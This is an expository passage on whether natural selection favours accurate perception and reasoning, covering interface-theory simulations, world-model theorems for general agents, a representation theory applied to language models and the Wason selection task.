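Animals have many payoff functions, though. Prakash and colleagues point out that eucalyptus leaves feed a hungry koala, do nothing for a full one that wants to mate, and poison a person. They fix the organism, its condition and the kind of action, and then examine one payoff function at a time, but a koala has to use the same eyes for all its payoff functions throughout its life.

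### Foragers with more than one goal

Berke and colleagues imagine a frog that lays its eggs in moderately salty pools and eats fly larvae that live in fresh ones. Suppose there are five pools, from the freshest to the saltiest, with payoffs of 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0 for laying eggs and 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 for finding larvae. A frog that only laid eggs could confuse the freshest pool with the saltiest without doing any worse, since both are useless to it. A frog that also eats has to distinguish them, because the freshest has the most larvae and the saltiest has none. No two pools have the same pair of payoffs, so the frog has to tell all five apart to do as well as possible at both tasks, although neither task requires this on its own.

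In 2012, Hoffman and a colleague acknowledged that organisms may have several payoff functions. They saw no reason why this should lead to accurate perception, but left the question open until someone built a detailed model. Berke and colleagues built one by modifying the simulations Hoffman's group had used.

Their simulated world contained 11 resources in a fixed order, and each of 1,000 agents saw every resource as either red or green, with the colours assigned at random at the start. Each generation lasted 100 rounds. In each round, the agents chose from 2 to 11 of the resources under a payoff function drawn from a fixed set. The researchers discarded any function that only rose or only fell, so as not to favour accurate perception. Each agent worked out which colour had the higher expected payoff under the current function and took a resource of that colour. Agents that collected more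 points tended to have more offspring, which inherited their parent's 11 colours, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching.

After 1,500 generations, the researchers looked at the most common strategy and counted it as veridical if the colour changed at most once along the order of resources, as when resources 1 to 5 look red and 6 to 11 look green. They tested nine different numbers of payoff functions, running the simulation 1,000 times for each.

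| Payoff functions | Runs in which a veridical strategy was the most common |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

With one payoff function, the simulation largely reproduced Hoffman's result. Most of the veridical 8 percent arose by accident, when the best resources happened to lie towards one end and a perception tuned to payoff also preserved the order. With 2,000 functions, 82 percent of agents in the final generations divided the resources into groups of five and six. Another 11 percent had a strategy that would have been veridical if one resource at one end had changed colour.

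Chance does not explain this. Only 22 of the 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible strategies are veridical. Twenty of these change colour once, at any of ten places and in either direction, and the other two use one colour throughout. Berke and colleagues count 24, which makes little difference. About 99 percent of the agents therefore started with a non-veridical strategy, and most mutations led to non-veridical strategies too.

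The computer drew the payoff functions at random, so many were nearly the same. This may be why veridical perception needed around 200 tasks to win most of the time. Berke and colleagues therefore ran another 9,000 simulations with only two tasks each, and varied how much the two payoff functions overlapped. When the functions were almost identical, non-veridical strategies won 90 percent of the runs. Veridical strategies won 91 percent when the functions overlapped by about half, and every run when they overlapped by about a tenth.

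The two-task results may exaggerate the effect of variety. Two payoff functions that overlap little must peak far apart, so their peaks are usually towards opposite ends of the range. The single-task runs showed that a peak towards one end can favour a veridical strategy even without a second task. A fairer test would also run each function of the pair alone. This objection applies less to the main simulations, which drew their functions from the same distribution whether they used one function or 2,000.

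Averaging all of an animal's payoff functions into one does not restore Hoffman's conclusion, because an animal never acts on the average. For example, when a predator interrupts someone eating an apple, the apple's value to that person depends on how well it would work as a missile instead of how good it is to eat.

### If perception could change with the goal

All of this assumes that an agent sees a resource in the same colour whatever it currently wants. If salty pools could look different to a hungry frog than to a frog ready to lay eggs, each goal could have its own interface, and none of them would have to be accurate.

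Many psychologists think human perception is fixed in this way. They call it cognitively impenetrable, meaning that what a person wants or knows does not change what they see. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of the same length look unequal even after the viewer has measured them. Goals can still change what people do with what they see, as they did for the agents in the simulation.

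Some of the evidence that perception is penetrable has not held up well. One study reported that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks. The effect disappeared when other researchers gave participants a different explanation for the backpack, which suggests that the original participants had guessed what the experimenters wanted to hear. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that the question is still controversial, and claim only that if perception is impenetrable, Hoffman cannot appeal to a separate interface for each goal.

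A version of the problem remains even if perception stays the same across tasks. An animal that perceives many features could devote one to each task, so that one colour marks where to lay eggs and another marks where to eat. Berke and colleagues reply that their result holds as long as the tasks far outnumber the features. People seem likely to meet this condition, since they may want a branch as firewood, a walking stick, a splint or a mast. It is less obvious that a dung beetle does, and Berke and colleagues allow that Hoffman's theory may fit animals with few goals.

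### What the winning agents got right

The veridical agents that won could tell only whether an amount was in the lower or upper half of a scale, so they could not distinguish 1 from 5. The programmers also gave every agent the current payoff function and the ability to calculate which colour was better under it, so the simulation does not show how such knowledge might evolve. The agents also never had to plan several steps ahead, which is the ability addressed by a recent theorem about world models.

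The simulation also assumes, as Hoffman's own simulations do, that the world contains resources with a real order. Berke and her co-workers refute the claim that selection will drive out accurate perception even in such a world, but their simulation cannot refute someone who doubts that such resources exist.

On a more moderate view, perception might be accurate about some things and misleading about others. Edelman (2014), in *Varieties of perceptual truth and their possible evolutionary roots*, accepts that perception is an interface and that percepts may not resemble objects. He argues that it can still be truthful about relations, and that selection should favour this. For example, an underground railway map shows stations as coloured dots and winding tunnels as straight lines, but a passenger can still use it to tell which station comes next. Similarly, a forager can see correctly which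 of two fruits is riper even if red resembles nothing in the fruit.

Prakash and colleagues consider a related objection, that many payoff functions may come close to preserving the world's structure even if few do so exactly. They answer that a function close to the real structure will also be close to countless structures that the world does not have, so selection would not favour the real one over the others. This answer is good for a single payoff function but weaker for many, because the payoffs for eggs, larvae and shelter may have nothing in common except that they all depend on the same pools. An imaginary structure that fitted one of these payoffs would fit the others only by luck.

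### Which distinctions are worth having

The frog needs accurate perception because it has several goals, but an animal with only one goal may also need to perceive facts about the world to judge what is useful. Martínez (2019), in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, presents a family of counterexamples to Hoffman in which an animal has to combine several pieces of information to find out what is useful. Suppose that a forager's valley has two kinds of fruit that look the same but smell different. One kind is edible when red and poisonous when green, and the other is edible when green and poisonous when red. If all four combinations of smell and colour are equally common, neither colour nor smell alone helps predict whether a fruit is edible. The forager's eyes therefore have to register the fruit's colour, and its nose the smell, before its brain can work out whether to eat it.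 Its eyes alone cannot present the fruit as good or bad.

In *When Does Less Information Pay?*, Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) examine a world small enough to check every case. The world has four equally likely states, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, and three tasks: naming the left digit, naming the right digit, and telling whether the two digits differ. An agent can represent this world in 15 ways, depending on which states it groups together. They calculate the highest accuracy an agent could reach with each representation.

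An agent with less information can perform better. Suppose the task is to name the left digit of a two-digit state. An agent that groups 00 with 01, and 10 with 11, has one bit of information about the world and is always right. An agent that groups 00 with 10, but recognises 01 and 11 individually, has 1.5 bits on average but is right only 75 percent of the time, because it has to guess when the state is 00 or 10. The order-preserving forager in Hoffman's example likewise has information it does not need and lacks the information it needs.

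But discarding information never improved accuracy. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues compared each representation with every finer one that kept all its distinctions and added more. In 135 such comparisons on single tasks, the finer representation allowed higher accuracy in 90 and the same accuracy in 45. It never lowered the achievable accuracy, because an agent can always ignore a distinction it does not need.

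Their results also show why a second goal matters so much. An agent can do any one of the three tasks perfectly by sorting the four states into two groups. To do any two of them perfectly, changing its answers to suit the task, it has to tell all four states apart, even though it was never rewarded for knowing the exact state.

Penalizing agents for the information they use can change which one does best. An agent that cannot distinguish any of the states gets half its answers right, while one that can pick out only state 11 has about 0.81 bits of information and gets three quarters right. If a correct answer is worth one point, the better-informed agent comes out ahead as long as the penalty per bit is less than 0.25 / 0.81, or about 0.31 points. Brains use energy, so a real animal will give up some distinctions. Nobody knows how large the penalty per bit is for a frog, and the scores in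 this small world measure accuracy, not offspring.

An animal's surroundings also change. Angelucci and colleagues, in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, modelled what they consider a more realistic environment and found that a strategy of partly accurate perception outcompetes an interface strategy in the long run. This fits the first premise of the argument from general intelligence, that our ancestors faced varied and often new problems.

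### Which distinctions language models keep

*Between Interface and Truth* (Dalla Riva, March 2026) developed a mathematical theory of agents that use one fixed representation for all their tasks, in which selection favours representations that keep exactly the distinctions the tasks require. Dalla Riva calls these representations ecologically veridical. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) then applied the theory to AI systems that learn by predicting the next word or part of a word in a text.

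Let W be the state of the world, C the text so far, Y the next word, and X the model's representation of W. The lowest average error that any model with this representation can reach is:

H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X)

The first term is the uncertainty about the next word that would remain even if one knew the state of the world. The second is the extra error from treating different states as the same. It is zero only if those states lead to the same predictions in practically every context that occurs in training.

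Suppose a river is equally likely to flow north or south, and that in one context out of ten the next word is its direction, "north" or "south". A model that does not distinguish the two possibilities loses one bit in each of those contexts, or 0.1 bits on average. If the training texts never depend on the river's direction, it loses nothing. Dalla Riva also considers a penalty on each bit of complexity. The model should then keep the distinction only if the penalty is less than 0.1 per bit.

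A language model usually has the same weights whatever the user asks, so the weights are comparable to fixed perception. A prompt can help the model make better use of distinctions it already has, but it cannot add new ones. If engineers adjust the weights separately for each task, a single representation no longer has to serve every task, and Hoffman's argument applies again to each one.

Dalla Riva tested the theory on very small models trained to predict the next symbol in programs written in Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets. The training data had no labels showing whether the brackets matched. After training, he measured how much more predictable real code was for the models than code with its brackets shuffled. Models trained only on code without brackets scored −0.002, which is effectively no difference. The score was 0.46 when a tenth of the training code had its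 brackets, and 0.78 when all of it did. Learning to predict the next symbol had made the models sensitive to bracket structure.

The same small models, trained on English, French and German, made larger errors on Italian and Finnish, and even larger ones on the Voynich manuscript, a medieval text in an unknown script. They also differed more from each other on these texts. The theory predicts this, because training does not favour keeping distinctions that matter only in texts outside the training data.

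These results concern the best representation for a given set of tasks, but do not guarantee that training or evolution will find it. They also concern only which states an agent can tell apart. A model could keep every necessary distinction and still misrepresent the distances or other relations between the states, so ecological veridicality is weaker than the kind Edelman has in mind.

The theory suggests that new goals are less of a problem for human beings than new distinctions. A person who can judge the weight and stiffness of a branch can use it for things no ancestor made, such as a desk leg. But selection did not directly favour preserving distinctions that no ancestral task required, such as whether the universe had a beginning.

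### Logic, mathematics and the theory of evolution itself

Hoffman's argument is about perception, and a similar case against logic is much harder to make. The argument works because a payoff can rise and fall while the amount of a resource keeps rising. Nothing similar happens with simple inferences. A forager who knows that the honey is in one of two trees, and finds that it is not in the first, should look in the second. This holds whether the trees are real or only icons. Creatures tuned to payoffs also have to compare them, and one that took 2 points to be more than 3 would lose to one that did not.

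So the argument could undermine nearly everything people believe about the physical world, even if it left simple logic and arithmetic intact. Astronomers, for example, learn about the early universe from instruments that they have to look at. Prakash and colleagues suggest that physical measurement and ordinary perception may be just two ways for an observer to use the same interface. If so, agreement between them would not be evidence about the world behind the interface, and sound reasoning would not help because it would start from the interface's icons.

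This creates a problem for Hoffman's own argument, which starts from a scientific theory about organisms, resources and offspring, all of which people learned about by looking. The Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* objects that Hoffman's theory contradicts itself and ends in solipsism, the view that one can know only one's own mind. Plantinga welcomes this kind of result, but Hoffman can't give up the theory of evolution because his argument depends on it.

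Prakash and colleagues answer that evolution has an abstract core of variation, selection and retention, which does not require DNA or organisms to exist as we perceive them. The theorems about payoff functions require only this core, and as mathematics they would hold in any world. But we cannot learn from mathematics that anything in the actual world varies, competes and reproduces. Biologists know that from fossils, breeding experiments and DNA, and the example of oxygen comes from observing what happens to people's bodies. If all of these are icons that hide what is really there, it is unclear why anyone should believe that the hidden world contains selection.

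In the Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, Hoffman and his co-authors respond to a related objection from the psychologist Hummel, that if the theory were true, nobody could ever know it. They reply that nobody can prove any scientific theory, because countless other theories will always fit the same data. This is correct, but it doesn't answer Hummel's objection. Data can support an ordinary theory without proving it, but the interface theory gives us a reason to doubt that the data are about the world at all.

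Hoffman could instead present the argument as a reduction to absurdity. He would assume, as most scientists do, that perception is broadly accurate and that evolution happened, and then show that these assumptions imply that perception is not accurate. This argument would not need its premises to be true, but it would show only that something in the ordinary scientific picture is wrong, not that the interface theory should replace it. The step from evolution to inaccurate perception would also have to be sound, and the simulations give good reason to think it is not for animals that use the same senses for many different goals.

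## The theorem that general agents contain world models

The foragers in Berke and colleagues' simulation had many goals but never had to carry out a plan. A hunter who wants to eat hare has to find where hares run, set and hide a snare, and come back the next morning, and each step makes sense only because of what he expects to follow. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that succeeds at enough multi-step goals must have an accurate world model, regardless of how it learned to act or how it works internally.

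The theorem is partly an answer to Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model. Brooks thought all intelligent behaviour could come from responding to one's surroundings moment by moment, with no internal representation of them. If people worked like this, their success at hunting would not be evidence that they know how hares and snares behave.

### An older claim about regulators

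A regulator is anything that keeps a system under control, as a thermostat controls a room's temperature. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) announced a theorem that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates.

Conant and Ashby proved something much weaker. Richens and colleagues explain that the theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must have one fixed response to each state of the system. That response can be the same for every state. Suppose a shopkeeper keeps a storeroom dark by nailing the shutters closed. Her response is the same for sun, cloud and night, and by Conant and Ashby's standard the closed shutters are a model of the sky. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good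 Regulator Theorem*, says that Conant and Ashby's paper may have the most misleading title and summary of any mathematics paper he has seen. According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), the theorem also depends on premises that are highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a different version. Whenever an agent keeps itself or its surroundings within acceptable limits, an observer can consistently describe it as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them based on what it senses. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they belong to the observer's description as much as to the agent. Keeping one thing steady is therefore poor evidence of knowledge. Richens and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion because they assume an agent that succeeds at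 many different goals.

### Environments, goals and failure rates

Researchers use the term "world model" for many things, including simulators and programs that generate video (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*). Richens and colleagues use it in a narrow sense. Their environment has a finite number of states, and in each state the agent can choose among a finite number of actions. Each action has a fixed probability, P, of leading to any particular next state. For example, a hunter who leaves a snare out overnight might have a 0.3 probability of finding a hare in it in the morning. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities with a known limit on their error.

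Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent always sees which state it is in, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a series of these sub-goals to be achieved in a fixed order, and its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of such a goal is the depth of its longest alternative.

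The failure rate, δ, compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible agent would achieve a certain goal 60 percent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 achieves it at least 0.9 × 60 = 54 percent of the time. The same agent achieves every other goal up to depth n at least 90 percent as often as the best possible agent would. This assumption concerns only how often the agent succeeds, so the agent does not have to reason in any particular way or even have consistent preferences.

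### A choice that works like a bet

Suppose someone asks the hunter either to raise his left hand immediately and then catch at most k hares in the next ten nights, or to raise his right hand immediately and then catch more than k. Apart from setting the snare each evening, nothing he does affects the number of hares, so his only real decision is which hand to raise. With P = 0.3, his chances are as follows.

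| k | Chance of at most k hares | Chance of more than k hares | Better hand to raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | Right |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | Right |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | Left |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | Left |

A perfect hunter switches from right to left when k reaches 3. An observer who knows nothing about snares can watch for the switch, divide 3 by 10, and estimate that the snare catches a hare on 0.3 of nights. The estimate is rough because the hunter would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.36. More nights would narrow the range.

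Mistakes make the result less precise. A hunter with a failure rate of 0.1 would still have to switch at 3, while one with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 2, 3 or 4.

The observer can repeat the procedure for every state, action and next state, so the agent's choices contain everything needed to simulate the environment. If the snare caught hares more often, a successful hunter would switch later, so his choices must depend on information about how well the snare works. The proof needs far fewer goals than the definition of the agent suggests. To find one probability, Richens and colleagues use about as many either-or goals as there are trials.

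But these goals are close to direct questions about probability, so the theorem is less surprising than its title suggests. Someone who wins every bet about how often a snare works obviously has information about how often it works. It is more surprising that the agent must have this information whatever its internal design, and that the information can also be used for other goals. Anyone with the full set of probabilities could in principle work out a good plan for any goal in the same environment.

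### How accurate the model has to be

With m trials, the average number of successes is mP. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's switch cannot be further from this average than √(mP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)). Each trial involves two sub-goals, which are getting into position and then getting the specified result, and raising a hand adds one more. A goal with m trials therefore has depth n = 2m + 1. Dividing by m and writing the result in terms of n gives the limit on the error:

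error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Take an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals up to depth 101, which allows 50 trials.

| True probability P | Largest possible error | Error as a share of P |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 148% |

For P = 0.01, the limit on the error is larger than the probability itself. An event this rare has a 60 percent chance of not happening at all in 50 trials, so even a perfect agent would always bet on the lower number. It would do the same if the event were impossible, so its bets would not reveal the difference. To guarantee an error of at most a tenth of P, the depth would have to be about 22,000.

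Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with limited foresight may not have to learn about rare events. This needs a small qualification, because the goal could be a rare event that only one action can bring about. An agent that ignored the event could then choose the wrong action and never succeed. An agent that does well on every goal therefore cannot be wholly ignorant of such events. It may still badly misjudge how likely they are, which is a serious gap in knowledge for a forager who might meet a leopard.

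Longer goals can make up for poor performance. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but it has the same limits as in the table if it maintains that rate on goals up to depth 901.

The formula is also looser than it needs to be. With P = 0.5 and 50 trials, it allows the switch to come anywhere from 22 to 28, but an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 would have to switch at exactly 25. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a tighter limit for agents with low failure rates. In a test at depth 100, the new limit was 0.0067, compared with 0.053 from the original formula.

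### Agents with only immediate goals

In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals all concern the next state can perform perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

Suppose nothing a traveller does affects tomorrow's weather. If her goal is to wake up to sunshine, every choice is equally good, so she acts perfectly whether the chance of sunshine is 1 percent or 99 percent. A longer goal can require her to choose now between a plan that succeeds only if it is sunny and one that succeeds only if it rains. Her first action is then a bet on the weather, and she needs to know the odds to choose well.

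An agent with immediate goals may still need to know which of two paths is more likely to lead to water, but it doesn't need to know how likely either is to do so. Animals that mostly react to what is in front of them could survive by ranking their options this way. The theorem therefore gives more reason to expect accurate knowledge in a species that plans ahead, for example by setting snares, than in these animals.

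### Recovering a model from behaviour

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of their procedure on a computer. They randomly generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. The agents learned about it by moving at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps, with ten agents trained for each length of time. The researchers then estimated the environment's probabilities from the agents' choices alone.

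With questions up to depth 100, the average error fell from 0.156 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.032 for those with 10,000. For the most experienced agents, the error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.032 at depth 100, but only to 0.031 at depth 600. This suggests that most of the remaining error came from what the agents had learned, not from the questions.

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption. The procedure still worked, because the agents did well on average. This matters for applying the result to people, who also fail completely at some things.

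But the researchers had built the agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one, even if the agent is imperfect. It does not test Brooks's claim that an agent without a model could do as well, which only the theorem addresses.

### Agents that guess or cannot see where they are

The original proof applies to agents that never act at random and always know which state they are in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

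The theorem applies to an agent that sometimes acts at random only if its failure rate is below one half. A hunter who tossed a coin to decide which hand to raise would succeed half the time, because his chances with the two hands add up to 100 percent. That is always at least half the best possible success rate, but his choices would reveal nothing about the snare. An agent that does better than this must have some information about the probabilities, though the limit on its errors is looser than for an agent that never acts at random.

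Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The goal "at most three hares in ten nights" covers 176 sequences of good and bad nights, but an agent that does not act at random only needs to be offered a choice between two sequences, such as catching a hare several nights in a row or catching nothing several nights in a row.

More surprisingly, the theorem also applies to agents that cannot see where they are. A hunter in thick fog might never know whether he had reached the snare, but with no time limit, he can wander at random and will eventually reach it as often as the goal requires. The only decision that needs knowledge is which hand to raise at the start. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick.

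The result fails if the goals concern only what the agent observes. If every state looks the same, an agent can achieve such goals perfectly without any information about the states behind its observations. The hunter in the fog needs to know about the snare only because his success depends on how many hares it catches, whether or not he sees them.

### Competence in some places and not others

Lu and colleagues object that no realistic agent is good at everything. They prove that if a fixed policy is imperfect and depends only on the current state and the goal, then for any failure rate below 1, the policy will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls compound, so an agent that is 99 percent as likely as the best agent to complete a step, and has to repeat that step 500 times, will succeed less than 1 percent as often as the best agent.

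This is a reason to judge an agent's knowledge piece by piece, though the original theorem still has content because Richens and colleagues assume good performance only up to a fixed depth. Lu and colleagues use goals that test one probability at a time, and certify only those probabilities on which the agent's choices fit the facts.

The researchers tried this in a maze with 625 states. When they put a key and a door in places where the agent had passed the test, it found nearly the best route from one to the other. When they put a pen and paper in places where it had failed, it often went round in circles. The setup partly produces this contrast, since the researchers had to know the true probabilities to decide which places passed. The experiment still illustrates how an agent can be reliable in one domain and unreliable in another.

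Lu and colleagues also prove that when an agent does badly at a set of goals, there is always a false model of the world in which its behaviour would count as good. If Paul hunts deer by running away from them, his behaviour alone doesn't show whether he understands distance but hunts badly, or plans well but believes that running away brings him closer. So although people's choices carry information about the world when they succeed, it is hard to tell from their failures whether they believe something false or have just planned badly.

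### Adapting to changed surroundings

In all these results, the goals vary but the environment stays the same. Human ancestors also moved from savannah to desert and tundra, where the same actions had different results. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies this kind of change and finds that adapting to it requires knowledge of causes.

The paper gives the example of a doctor who sorts patients by risk and moves to a new ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. She knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients. To keep making good decisions, she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms.

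Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent makes the best decision after every change of a certain broad kind, an observer can reconstruct the causal relations among all the variables that affect how well it does. If its decisions are slightly worse, the reconstruction is slightly inaccurate and may leave out weak causes. Rare exceptions include a variable that affects how much an outcome varies but not its average.

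Adapting to a new environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one. The Yanomamö hunters know that a cloud of insects at the mouth of a burrow means an armadillo is inside. As long as nothing changes, this is all they need to know to choose a burrow. But if smoke from a bush fire drives the insects away, the hunters can't adapt reliably without knowing which animal's presence causes the other's. If armadillos attract insects, there may still be armadillos in the burrows, but if insects attract armadillos, the hunters should look elsewhere.

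This is closer to the conditions in the first step of the argument from general intelligence, in which our ancestors faced varied and often new problems. But the assumptions are very demanding, since the agent has to know what has changed and cope with changes to every relevant variable. No group of foragers ever did that. Richens and Everitt expect agents that can cope with fewer changes to have some of the causal knowledge, but they do not prove it. Their proof also covers only decisions that do not affect the relevant facts, such as the doctor's judgement of risk. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended it to sequences of decisions that do affect those facts.

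### From competence to truth

These theorems support a claim that the replies to Plantinga based partly on intuition. Paul's odd desires might make up for a false belief about tigers in one encounter. But if he achieved many different goals involving tigers, deer and rivers, including some that took several steps, his choices would have to carry accurate information about how tigers, deer and rivers behave, whatever he believed or wanted.

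However, a system can carry information about the world without having true beliefs about it. A person who followed a huge book listing the best action for every goal in every situation would be a perfect agent. An observer could recover a world model from the entries, even though the book has no beliefs and the person might not understand anything. Richens and colleagues accept that they have not shown whether an agent uses its model to plan, and they make no claim about what it knows. Plantinga could accept the theorem and still doubt that it has anything to do with the content of people's beliefs.

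The link with truth also depends entirely on the agent actually achieving its goals. Richens and colleagues consider an agent whose actions would achieve its goals if the world were as its model represents it. The same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. If a tribe had a consistent but mistaken theory of the weather, an observer could infer the theory from the tribe's choices, but would have to check it against the actual weather to learn that it was wrong.

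Hoffman could accept the theorem too. Richens and colleagues start with a set of states and prove that the agent has accurate information about how one state leads to another. If those states are only icons, as in Hoffman's desktop analogy, the agent has an accurate model of the icons and may know nothing about what lies behind them.

The theorem is less help with the last step of the argument from general intelligence, which extends the ability to find truths to subjects with no bearing on survival. The proof establishes accuracy separately for each probability, and each time it requires success at goals that depend on that probability. So success with snares implies accurate information about snares, but not about stars. Richens and Everitt's result has a similar limit. The early universe affected everything that later happened on Earth, but no forager ever had to adapt to a different early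 universe, so foragers' success didn't require accurate information about it.

Richens and colleagues suggest how broader abilities might have evolved. If our ancestors had to make simple either-or choices about where to go and get them right the first time, perhaps because a mistake could kill them, they would have needed a world model. The same model could then have supported planning, imagination and an understanding of other minds, without any special selection pressure such as life in large groups. This would help explain why the abilities people needed for hunting also work for other purposes. But it assumes that our ancestors succeeded at such choices across a wide range of problems. The theorem shows that an agent that does so must contain a world model, but it doesn't show that natural selection would produce such an agent rather than an animal with a collection of good heuristics.

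Modern people have more goals than foragers did, and one of them, landing on the Moon, certainly required accurate information about gravity. But in the theorem, an agent is whatever chooses the actions. On the flights to the Moon, a crew, a large ground staff and several computers chose them together, so the model could have been spread among them without any one person having all of it.

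## The four-card task and whether human reasoning is general

The theorem about world models connects accurate information with goals that an agent already achieves, but it does not show how well people reason about subjects they have never had to deal with. Psychologists have studied this with a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, because they can change its subject while keeping what looks like the same logic.

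Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule to test is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. What is the smallest set of cards you must turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four?

Most people choose D alone, or D and 3. The right answer is D and 7.

| Card | Could its other side break the rule? |
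|---|---|
| D | Yes, if the number is not 3 |
| F | No, because the rule is only about cards with a D |
| 3 | No, because a D would fit the rule and any other letter would be irrelevant to it |
| 7 | Yes, if the letter is D |

No letter behind the 3 could break the rule, because the rule doesn't say that every 3 has a D behind it. People are tempted to turn the card over because a D would fit the rule. According to *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Wason used examples and explanations to warn people against reading the rule in reverse, but very few got the puzzle completely right even then.

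### From letters to beer

Now suppose the cards stand for four people in a bar, with each person's drink on one side and age on the other. The cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16. The rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and the task is to find out whether anyone is breaking it. Most people see that they have to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. Those two cards correspond to the D and the 7.

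Van Lier, Revlin and De Neys (2013), in *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking*, put the usual success rate at about 10 percent for rules like the one about letters. Tossing a coin for each card would give the right answer 6 percent of the time. For rules about social exchange, such as "If you drive my car, you have to fill up afterwards", the usual rate is 65 to 80 percent.

In *The Wason Selection Task*, Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017) combined 228 experiments and compared the four most commonly reported answers. If P is the first half of the rule ("one side shows a D") and Q is the second ("the other side shows a 3"), the correct cards are P and not-Q.

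| Kind of rule | Experiments | P only | P and Q | P, Q and not-Q | P and not-Q (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, as with letters and numbers | 104 | 36% | 39% | 5% | 19% |
| Everyday facts, such as how someone travels to a city | 44 | 23% | 37% | 11% | 29% |
| What people must do, as with beer | 80 | 13% | 19% | 4% | 64% |

These percentages overstate success because they leave out everyone who gave some other answer. In one experiment, 20 of 351 participants chose the correct pair, which is 6 percent of all participants but 9 percent of those who gave one of the four answers.

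### A mechanism for catching cheats

If people had a general procedure for testing rules of the form "if P, then Q", it should work about as well for letters as for beer. The task matters to the argument from general intelligence mainly because performance differs so much between the two, while the argument's third step is that human reasoning does not depend on subject matter.

Cosmides and Tooby, in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, hold that the mind contains many specialised mechanisms, including ones for choosing mates, learning grammar and navigating. In 1989 Cosmides used the card task to argue for a mechanism that detects cheats. She reasoned that our ancestors traded favours for many generations and that anyone who failed to notice people taking favours without returning them would have lost out, whereas survival never depended on testing rules about letters and numbers.

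Some evidence suggests that people look for cheats even when this departs from the usual logic of the task. Suppose the rule is "If you fill up my car, then you may drive it". The usual logic is to check the people who filled up (P) and the people who didn't drive (not-Q). Cosmides found that most people given a rule like this instead check the people who drove and the people who didn't fill up, which is how one would catch a cheat. Van Lier and colleagues cite further evidence that the Shiwiar of the Ecuadorian Amazon also do better with rules about exchange, and that children can spot cheats at four.

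People also do well with safety rules, such as wearing a wetsuit to surf in cold water, and supporters of specialised mechanisms attribute this to a separate mechanism for avoiding hazards. If they are right, a person's success on the bar version of the task is weak evidence of how well they would reason about cosmology, for which nobody has a specialised mechanism.

### Whether the two versions ask the same question

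The letter and drinking versions may differ in more than their subject. A single D with a 7 on its back would make the claim about letters false. A 16-year-old with a beer breaks the rule about drinking, but the rule is still in force. So people given the letters have to judge whether a statement is true, while people given the drinking version take the rule for granted and look for someone breaking it. *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?* (Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues, 2001) distinguishes descriptive rules, "If P, then Q", from rules of the form "If P, then must Q".

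This difference could explain much of the gap without a mechanism for detecting cheats. Telling people to look for rule-breakers points them to the combination of P and not-Q, which they must find for themselves in the version with letters. The difference could also explain the answers about filling up the car. The only way to abuse a conditional permission is to use it without meeting the condition, so anyone who understands the word "may" should check the drivers and the people who did not fill up.

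Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995), in *Relevance theory explains the selection task*, explain the answers by how people understand language. On their account, people infer directly testable consequences of the rule, starting with those that come to mind most easily. They stop when the rule seems as relevant as they expected, and choose the cards that would test the consequences they have inferred. In the version with letters, the first consequence may be that there is a 3 behind the D, and many people stop there.

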